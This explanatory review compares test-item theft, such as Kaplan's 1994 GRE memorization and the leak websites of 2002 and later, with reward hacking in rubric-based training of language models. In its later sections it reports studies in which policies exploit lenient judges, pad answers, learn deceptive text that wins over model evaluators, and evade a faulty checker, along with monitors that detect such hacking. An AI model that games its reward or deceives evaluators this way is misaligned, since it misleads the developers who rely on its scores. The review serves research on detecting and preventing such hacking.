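Twenty-two employees of Kaplan, the world's largest test preparation company, took the computerized GRE in the second half of 1994. The fullest account is by the judge in the lawsuit that followed, Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*.

ETS had drawn every test from a single pool of questions since the launch, although it had assured a New York State Senate committee in May that the program used many pools at once. In August Jose Ferreira, who ran Kaplan's GRE courses, sent three employees to take the test and then took it himself. ETS switched to a second pool at the beginning of October, so three more employees who took the test between October 28 and November 15 saw different questions from the August group, but many of the same questions as one another. Fifteen others around the country took it in late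 November and early December, and Ferreira compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. Only 18 of the 22 test takers could have contributed to the list, because the four who went in August had seen the old pool.

Kaplan told ETS that its employees had collected 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If so, the whole pool held fewer than 300 questions. Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, later said in a deposition that she was concerned that so few people had recovered so many questions and that their tests had overlapped so heavily. She accepted that one or two good memorizers could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage.

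ETS staff had foreseen this. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, quotes internal documents that the lawsuit made public. A year before the launch, two test developers worried that a group might memorize parts of the pool and combine them. Another test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule this out.

How easy the theft was remains in dispute. Ferreira told the Los Angeles Times that the employees were instructed only to remember what they could, and that assigning ten questions to each would have been more efficient. Motz thought a jury could reasonably find that the theft was an organized national effort and that Kaplan had exaggerated how easy it was. No one showed that ordinary examinees had cheated. Viadero (1998) reported in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that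 when Kaplan settled the case for $150,000 in January 1998, it said it had acted without concrete evidence of widespread cheating. The case is good evidence that a small group could steal most of the pool, but not that scores had risen.

ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and offered it in fewer weeks through August 1995. It began rotating pools in January, sped up work on new ones, and promised to show each question to a smaller share of examinees. It also kept the paper GRE until 1999, two years longer than planned. ETS said it delayed the change to give students more flexibility, while Kaplan claimed credit for the delay, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995).

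The October change of pool accidentally tested how well replacing questions works. It immediately made the questions from August useless, but about six weeks after the first Kaplan employee saw the new pool, the company had most of the new questions too.

### Why a few people can recover most of a pool

Suppose every item in use has exposure rate $r$, and $n$ people memorize everything they see. The chance that at least one of them has seen a given item is

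$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

With equal rates, this is also the share of the next examinee's test that the group can expect to know. With unequal rates, the expected share is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\left[1 - (1 - r_i)^n\right]$$

for a test of $L$ items from a bank of $N$. The group then knows a larger share of the next test than of the bank, because popular items are both easier to steal and more likely to come up again. For a single thief, $n = 1$, the expression reduces to the average test overlap.

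The table shows the share of the next test that a group would know if all the items in use had the same exposure rate.

| Exposure rate | 1 person | 5 people | 18 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 60% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 63% |

Real test takers remember less than this. If they remember half of what they see, about twice as many of them are needed to recover the same share. Even then, the common 20% ceiling offers little protection against a team the size of Kaplan's. A 1% ceiling offers a good deal of protection against that team, but much less against a website with a hundred contributors.

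In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) examined three adaptive-testing methods under organized theft. They found the damage could be very severe, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. Maximum-information selection with Sympson-Hetter control was the most vulnerable method.

The arithmetic above suggests why. Items stolen in a pool's first week can help everyone who later takes the test from that pool, while items stolen in its last week help almost nobody. As for the selection method, Sympson-Hetter control can leave much of the bank unused. In the extreme case, a 20-item test with a 20% exposure ceiling would use only 100 items from a bank of 400. Five thieves would then know 67% of the next test, compared with 23% if the program used the whole bank evenly. The stolen items would also be the most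 discriminating, and these distort the ability estimate most.

### The GRE websites of 2002

On August 6, 2002, ETS announced that it had found Chinese- and Korean-language websites offering questions from live versions of the computerized GRE. Examinees had memorized the questions, reconstructed them together and posted them with answers, according to the ETS statement reprinted in *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice from CERNET, China's education and research network.

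The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* reported that average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS compared more than 40 other countries and found no cause for suspicion. The rise did not appear in the quantitative or analytical sections, according to the Associated Press' *GRE Probe Reveals Online Answers* (2002).

An easier test doesn't explain the difference, because it should have raised scores in the other countries too. Better English teaching in China and Korea could have raised verbal scores alone, but graduate deans had been complaining that some applicants' English fell well short of their scores. These complaints were an independent check on the scores, like a gold score in model training but far less precise. ETS did not know how many of the roughly 55,000 people who took the test in those countries each year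 had cheated.

It is less clear what happened when ETS changed the pool. Mayfield (2002), in *A D-Minus for Computer Exams*, reported that verbal scores in the affected countries increased each time a new pool came in. Taken literally, this is the opposite of what should happen with fresh questions. Scores may have risen while each pool was in use, as its questions reached the websites, or each pool may have leaked faster than the one before. The ETS statement has no figures by pool, so the 2002 case doesn't show whether replacing a pool lowered scores even briefly.

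If ETS was still using exposure control conditional on ability, as it was in early 1999, the leak happened under one of the stricter methods available. Separate limits for each ability level do little against a website that collects items from people at every level and shows the whole list to anyone. Mayfield reported that each pool stayed in use for two or three months, which gave contributors plenty of time to post items.

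John Yopp, an ETS vice president, told The Dartmouth that ETS couldn't find a way to make the computer version secure in those countries. ETS went back to paper there, with two test dates in the following year instead of testing six days a week. It retired each paper form after use, so memorizing one was no help to later examinees.

A program that tests continually can't easily do the same. In 2005 ETS planned a GRE that would use every question only once and start at the same time worldwide, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test* (2005). Yet a Reuters report that Arab News carried in 2011 describes a computerized test that still reused questions outside China. Chinese examinees flew to other Asian countries to take it. Volunteers collected questions from people who had just finished and posted an edited list with answers by the end of the day. They asked morning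 examinees to report first so that afternoon examinees could benefit. ETS could not introduce new questions fast enough to keep ahead of them.

The GMAT, the business school admissions test, had a similar leak. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008) describes Scoretop.com, a website that for five years charged $30 a month for access to GMAT questions, some of them still in use. The testing program periodically refreshed its question pool during that time, but the site evidently stayed in business because its users could supply the new questions too.

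Taking an item out of use for a time does not reliably make it secure again either. In October 2010 ETS mistakenly used a test form from 2005 and canceled about 24,000 scores, according to China Economic Review's *Canceled GRE scores 'disaster' for Chinese students*. ETS did not wait for evidence that the scores had risen, evidently assuming that five years out of use had not made the form safe.

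### People who meet the same question twice

Those cases all involve groups that shared questions. People who meet a question again on their own seem to gain much less from it.

The clearest study, *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (O'Neill, Sun and colleagues, 2015), followed 988 candidates who took the American Board of Family Medicine's certification exam twice in one year. The board randomly assigned each candidate one of two forms for the first attempt and gave them the other form for the second. The forms shared 99 questions, so every candidate's second test mixed old questions with new ones.

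Estimated ability rose by 0.187 logits, the units of the ability scale. On the second attempt, candidates did only 0.029 logits better on the repeated questions than on the new ones. For someone with an even chance on a question, that raises the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra correct answer across all 99. Candidates changed about 15% of the repeated questions from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. Most of the net improvement therefore came from gains that also helped with new questions. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the small average could hide larger gains by a few candidates who looked up the answers between attempts.

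Other studies of professional exams had similar results. Feinberg, Raymond and Haist (2015), in *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams*, found that people who repeated an identical form gained no more than people who received a parallel one. Repeaters chose the same wrong option on 68% of the items they had first answered incorrectly. In *CAT: Taking Items Twice?*, a study of 178 people who repeated a 90-item adaptive exam, examinees changed an average of four wrong answers to right and three right answers to wrong.

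Zhou and Cao (2020), however, found in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* that repeaters on a licensing test tended to gain more if they received the same form twice. Meta-analyses of cognitive ability tests, which Sommer and Arendasy review, put the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate one. More than half of the gain on an identical form thus seems to come from ordinary practice, but the rest is still substantial.

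The main difference between the repeaters and the website users is probably access to the right answers. A candidate who failed a question and never learned why is likely to fail it again. Website users got a list of questions with answers, including many questions they had never seen in a test. Seeing an item is most dangerous when the examinee also learns which response earns the point. This matters for the comparison with model training, where every response receives a score.

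Publishing test questions doesn't always raise scores much. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* covers 199 medical school exams given after a decision to disclose questions to students. The share of reused, previously disclosed questions grew from none to 48.4%. The average proportion of correct answers was 0.70 at the start and never exceeded 0.76, and the questions distinguished stronger students from weaker ones about as well as before. The small change in difficulty appeared among reused questions that had not been disclosed, so disclosure doesn't explain it. Disclosure may have had little effect because studying thousands of published questions is close to studying the subject, unlike studying a short list of questions likely to appear the next day.

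### How programs detect prior knowledge

A leaked item produces answers that don't fit the response curve. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, an examinee one unit below average ability has a 12% chance of correctly answering an item one unit above average difficulty. Three correct answers in a row on such items would happen about once in 600 attempts. If the same examinee misses easier new items, prior knowledge of the harder items becomes a plausible explanation.

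Response times are a second clue, since a fast, correct answer to a hard question is more suspicious than a slow one. According to *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, people who recognize an identical item can answer it faster because they spend less time reading and solving it. A program could flag suspiciously fast answers during the test and switch the examinee to a reserve pool.

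Both methods compare answers with what the examinee's ability predicts, but the program estimates ability from the same answers. If much of the test has leaked, the estimate will already be too high and the correct answers will look normal. Cheaters can also avoid suspicion by getting some items wrong on purpose. Some of the organizers in the 2011 Arab News story told test-takers to make five mistakes so that suspiciously high scores would not expose the network.

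Programs can instead track each item over time. If a secret question is leaking, more people should get it right on later uses, after allowing for their ability. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* applied this check to a British examination for physicians and found no significant change in difficulty when questions appeared a second or third time, so reuse doesn't always lead to leakage. But Choe, Zhang and Chang wrote in a 2018 abstract, quoted in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, that compromise persists even with sophisticated exposure controls.

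### What replacement adds, and whether generated items can supply it

The effects of exposure limits and replacement can be compared in a simple model. Suppose $m$ examinees a week post everything they saw, the program uses all its items equally often, and it replaces the entire pool every $D$ weeks. After $t$ weeks, the posts cover about $1 - e^{-mrt}$ of the pool. Averaged over the pool's life, the share of a test that a reader of the posts would know is

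$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-x}}{x}, \qquad x = m\,r\,D$$

With 10 posters a week, an exposure rate of 5% and a new pool every 10 weeks, $x$ is 5 and the average share is 80%. Either cutting the exposure rate to 1% or replacing the pool every two weeks reduces the average share to 37%. Doing both reduces it to 9%.

Either change requires the same number of items. At an exposure rate of $r$, a test of $L$ items needs a pool of $L/r$, so the program has to write $52L/(rD)$ items a year. For a 30-item test, that is about 3,100 items in the first case and 15,600 in either of the next two. Once a program uses its items evenly, any further protection depends on the supply of new ones. If the program doesn't replace its items, a lower exposure rate only delays the loss, because the share of known items keeps growing toward 100% as long as people keep posting.

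Cheaper items would therefore help a great deal. Sommer and Arendasy review methods for generating items automatically, some of which use language models. Several of these methods distinguish *radicals*, the features that determine an item's difficulty, from *incidentals*, surface details that don't. In an arithmetic problem, the number of steps might be a radical and the people's names an incidental. Changing only the incidentals gives many versions of one item with nearly the same difficulty, which makes it easier to fill parallel pools.

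Those versions protect least. When a retest differs from the first test only in surface features, score gains are often almost as large as on an identical form. Sommer and Arendasy favor the explanation that examinees learn which solution strategies suit which features of a problem, and can then use them on any item with the same features. New names and numbers are enough to defeat someone who has only memorized an answer key, but not to remove the advantage of having learned how to solve that kind of item. Sommer and Arendasy recommend that developers also generate items that combine different radicals but have the same difficulty, though this is harder to do.

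## Judge errors and missing criteria as two sources of reward hacking

A leaked test item was sound until people learned the answer, but a rubric can reward bad work without any leak, either because the judge misapplies a criterion or because a criterion is missing. In the example of the toddler's fever, the criterion was sound, but the judge wrongly accepted "contact a doctor if you are worried" as a list of warning signs. Suppose instead that a response gives the warning signs and the right dose in tidy sections, then adds two pages on rare diseases and a false claim about antibiotics. A judge that made no mistakes would still give it full marks, because no criterion in that rubric covers padding or false claims.

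Changing the rubric affects these faults differently. Adding a criterion against false claims does nothing about the vague line on doctors, and a more careful judge still passes the two pages on rare diseases. Both faults raise the training score, so it can't be used to tell which one is responsible.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge errors from missing criteria by changing one part of the evaluation at a time. They had stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses to find judge errors, then removed the rubric and kept the stronger judges to find missing criteria.

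They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The gold score came from a panel of three models from different families: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*, the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 prompts held out from training. For each criterion at checkpoint $t$, let $N_t$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_t$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let $w$ be its weight. Then, summing over all the criteria of all the prompts,

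$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the panel unanimously rejects only the second, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. The measure is cautious because it counts a credit as wrong only when every panel member rejects it.

The table shows the results alongside each judge's error rates on the untrained model's responses. An error is a verdict that disagrees with the panel's majority, and each rate is a share of all verdicts.

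| Run | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Both judges erred more often by accepting than by rejecting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes this pattern as typical of rubric judges. Wrong acceptances are also more dangerous. According to *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), they can reinforce the failure itself, whereas wrong rejections can slow learning.

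The judges' ordinary errors can explain much of the initial rate of wrong credits, without any learned exploit. The untrained model's medical responses met about 29% of the criteria by weight. With the error rates above, roughly 31% of the weak judge's credits and 16% of the strong judge's would have been wrong before training began. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different sets of prompts. The strong judge's rate stayed close to its starting level, while the weak judge's roughly doubled.

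Some of that climb could come from real improvements running out, which would leave a larger share of new credit wrong. But the amount of wrong credit also grew. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gold score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher gold scores, but their exploitation rates climbed by about the same 25 points.

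The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate benchmark that scores medical conversations against physician-written criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and had barely changed by step 450.

The policy had never trained on the rubrics for the 300 evaluation prompts. Unlike memorized test answers, which help only on the items they belong to, the policy's habits earned wrong credit even on new criteria. Some stock criteria probably appeared in both sets, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the wrong credit.

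The evidence has two main weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the panel is not clearly better than the strong training judge. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point agreement measure, and the strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the contrast between the two judges is better supported.

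Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign than calling on a panel at every checkpoint. They had the policy write ten responses per prompt with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. It followed the gold score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the gold score's peak.

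### Three ways to accept an unmet criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had a language model state the structural reason for each one. The reasons fell into three groups of similar size.

- Partial credit for a compound requirement (36.0%). The criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, say, and the judge accepts the recommendation alone.
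- Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%). The response never makes the required statement, but the judge infers it from context.
- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The judge accepts a related concept, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The proportions barely varied during training or between medicine and science. They were also nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. So the policies do not seem to have exhausted one kind of loophole and moved on to another. However, categories this broad could hide smaller shifts, and a model rather than a person did the sorting.

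Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the second kind of error. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had a strong model delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the editing model instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the judges retained 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Deleting the required content thus affected the verdicts more than deleting generic statements did, but much less than it should have.

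### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To test for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge. When a panel of three judges had the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The panel's ratings suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its responses had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones.

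These changes match what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

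Judge errors made the losses larger. In medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable, but they count against the style that training had produced, so the share of readers who would prefer the untrained model may be lower than 78.4%.

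*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other models, but not in writing or dialogue, where judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. In science, the result depended on the judge, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and another in 90.3%.

That paper also identifies the weighted sum as a cause, apart from missing criteria, because a response that misses the decisive advice can make up the points by meeting easier, less important criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on physicians' criteria kept out of training. The model scored 54.1 on these criteria before training and 26.0 after. The researchers then kept the wording of every training criterion but grouped the criteria so that a group earned points only if all its criteria were met. This raised the trained model's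 score to 34.9. Giving the criteria different weights (25.3) or making the answers 42% shorter (27.1) made little difference. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, so the way criteria are combined matters a good deal, but most of the loss remained.

### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows beforehand which mistakes a judge will make. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the mistakes themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric, and the other looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

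$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature. Because the two parts are recorded separately, it is easy to see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus.

Wang and colleagues tried four features on each of two data sets, one for following instructions and one for medical conversations, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the total and clean scores and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had both crossed their thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

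The numbers in brackets are odds ratios from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted preference | Onset, instruction following | Onset, medical |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | never | step 68 (1.02) |
| Particular words | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
| Fixed layout | step 301 (0.86) | never |
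| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |

Within each data set, the policy found the bonus sooner when the feature tended to accompany good work. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes such a feature more common along with the good work, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. This evidence is only suggestive, because with three hacked runs per data set, a perfect ordering in both would occur by chance once in 36 tries.

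They suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. That would have kept loophole exposure (how often the policy writes a flawed kind of response, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it) close to zero. Hacking might have appeared in a longer run.

Reward hacking hurt performance. Training without a planted bias raised the medical benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Instruction-following scores after training were 33.3 without a planted bias and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus.

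Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to detect hacking from the training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, tests that guess with its own calculations and then narrows down when the hacking began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples from one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. General-purpose coding agents also detected the hacking in all six runs but estimated its start less accurately. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

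The planted bonus doesn't depend on the rubric, so rewriting every criterion would leave it in place. Only changing the judge would remove it. Natural biases are less cleanly separated from the criteria, but a judge's general bias toward confident or flattering text could also persist after a rewrite.

### Judges that look better before training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that agreement with a stronger evaluator can be a misleading guide for choosing a judge to reduce reward hacking caused by judge errors. The study used a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

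All the judges that scored without reasoning first, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Larger ones only delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving on the gold score, mostly after about step 700. Yet before policy training, the two kinds of judge had scored similarly on an agreement measure where 100 is perfect, with 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policy still hacked it.

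Liu and colleagues found that the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had succeeded by learning to write deceptive text that won over model evaluators without doing the task. The gold judge rated this text highly, so the gold score didn't reveal the hacking. The policy also won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's written reasoning led to ordinary hacking instead, with a low gold score. Learning from that reasoning may have passed on the gold judge's errors as well as its skill, although this doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 also favored the deceptive text.

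Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared a dozen ready-made judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics. They also found that a judge's agreement with reference judges did not reliably predict the quality of the policies trained with it. On hard medical prompts, two judges had nearly the same agreement, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but training with Gemma 4 26B produced some of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B produced policies worse than the untrained model. Very low agreement was still a warning sign, since a judge at 0.54 left the smallest policy well below where it had started. Because the final scores came from judges applying rubrics, the comparison could not detect harm caused by criteria missing from those rubrics.

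### What each kind of change could repair

Rewording should help most where a criterion's wording leads the judge into error. Fan and Yoon give the example of "considers the patient's location", which a response can seem to satisfy by noting that guidelines vary by region. "Asks for the patient's location" is harder to misjudge. Their method revises such criteria during training, shifts weight toward requirements that the policy often misses, and checks that the required content is present. A model trained this way scored 13.0 on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training. Removing the revisions and reweighting lowered the score by 3.2 points. But a new run with the finished rubric from the start scored only 9.0, so the clearer wording alone does not explain the gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

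Compound criteria look like the easiest to repair because a developer can split them into separate requirements, but splitting also changes the scores. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split compound criteria in a medical benchmark and had the same judge regrade the same responses. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points where a criterion had asked for at least one of several things, and rose by 19 where it had asked for all of them. Partial credit has both benefits and drawbacks for training, because it lets the policy earn reward for the easy part of a requirement and ignore the rest.

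Evidence also suggests that judges pay limited attention to wording. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judge to accept a criterion only if every part of it was met, but the most common error was still accepting one with a part missing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which researchers reversed the meaning of medical criteria and left the responses unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

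Clearer wording can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. On two other data sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Fixing a missing criterion requires adding to the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a needless high-risk medical test to an answer barely changed the ordinary rubric score, because no criterion forbade it. The researchers then added a clause to each group of criteria naming a failure that cancels the group's credit, and the same edit lowered the score by 5.8 points. The effect on training was smaller, with policies trained with these clauses scoring 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and policies trained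 without them scoring 34.5. With only three runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

It is also hard to add every missing criterion to a rubric. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for gaps in rubrics written by physicians, and by majority vote the models judged that the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion the prompt implied. The models often disagreed about which rubrics had which flaws, so the exact figure is unreliable, but even experts evidently write incomplete rubrics.

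A different judge can reduce wrongly given credit, as the strong judge did in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, and it can remove a bias that only the old judge had. But it can't reward or penalize what the rubric leaves out unless it also rates overall quality. Replacing a judge with one of similar strength may not reduce errors much if both accept partial answers and loose paraphrases, and combining judges doesn't help with errors they share.

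## What counts as exposure when the test-taker is a model in training

In testing, exposure starts when an examinee reads an item and can pass it on. In rubric training, the policy usually doesn't see the criteria. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for instance, it receives only the question, while the judge also receives the rubric and a source passage for checking the response. Rubrics would therefore almost never count as exposed if exposure required reading, as it does in testing.

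### Learning the rules from the score

A policy can learn what a judge accepts without reading the criteria, because it receives a score for every response. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. One version of the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The models could not read this rule, but one learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Each training problem appeared only once, so neither model could have memorized an answer, but the checker stayed the same throughout training.

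Most people who retake an exam lack this kind of feedback. Exams also have many test-takers, so keeping an item's exposure rate low limits how much later examinees can learn about it from earlier ones. Training has only one test-taker, the policy, which carries what it learns at each step into the next. Using a criterion on only 5% of prompts may slow that learning, but there is no second policy for which the criterion is still new.

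A model can pick up another model's habits, though, when developers train it on the other's responses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which 1.2% of such responses contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without these examples also learned to hack, but their true performance only stopped improving. The examples may therefore have made hacking worse without making it much more common.

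### Counting rewarded exploits

How often training uses a criterion is therefore a poor measure of risk. A criterion can score thousands of responses without teaching the policy a shortcut, as long as none of the responses contains one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, count the rewards that a shortcut earns instead. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, the loophole exposure of a flawed pattern is

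$$x = N\,p\,f$$

Here $p$ is the pattern's *propensity*, the share of the untrained policy's responses that contain it, and $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. One pattern appears in 4% of them, and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, so its exposure is about 3.1. Another appears in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second pattern as more dangerous. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the first one sooner, because it would be rewarded more often.

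The study tested this prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. The study tracked 14 kinds of worthless response. Some had no content, such as stray symbols or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Others included text endorsing the response, such as a claim that it was correct or an imitation of a grader's verdict.

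Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled responses fit any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given them a combined exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with worthless answers that fit a pattern. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how the judges rated it.

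Before each run, they measured propensity from 4,000 responses and the judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems, and recorded the resulting exposures. They then trained the model for 300 steps of 256 responses, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, they checked what share of test responses contained a given pattern and were wrong but were approved by the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

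### Which pattern the policy exploited first

Lyu and colleagues' main experiment had 36 GRPO runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more used the other three judges to test whether the prediction transferred, and the last three used a policy with no planted patterns.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern the policy exploited. The last column gives the probability, across the 24 runs with the original four judges, that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance.

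| Measure | First exploited pattern named correctly | Exploited ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate, and ranked first only on the product of the two. The difference is smaller in the last column, where the false-positive rate alone separates most of the patterns that a policy will exploit from those it won't, and exposure mainly improves the choice among the dangerous ones.

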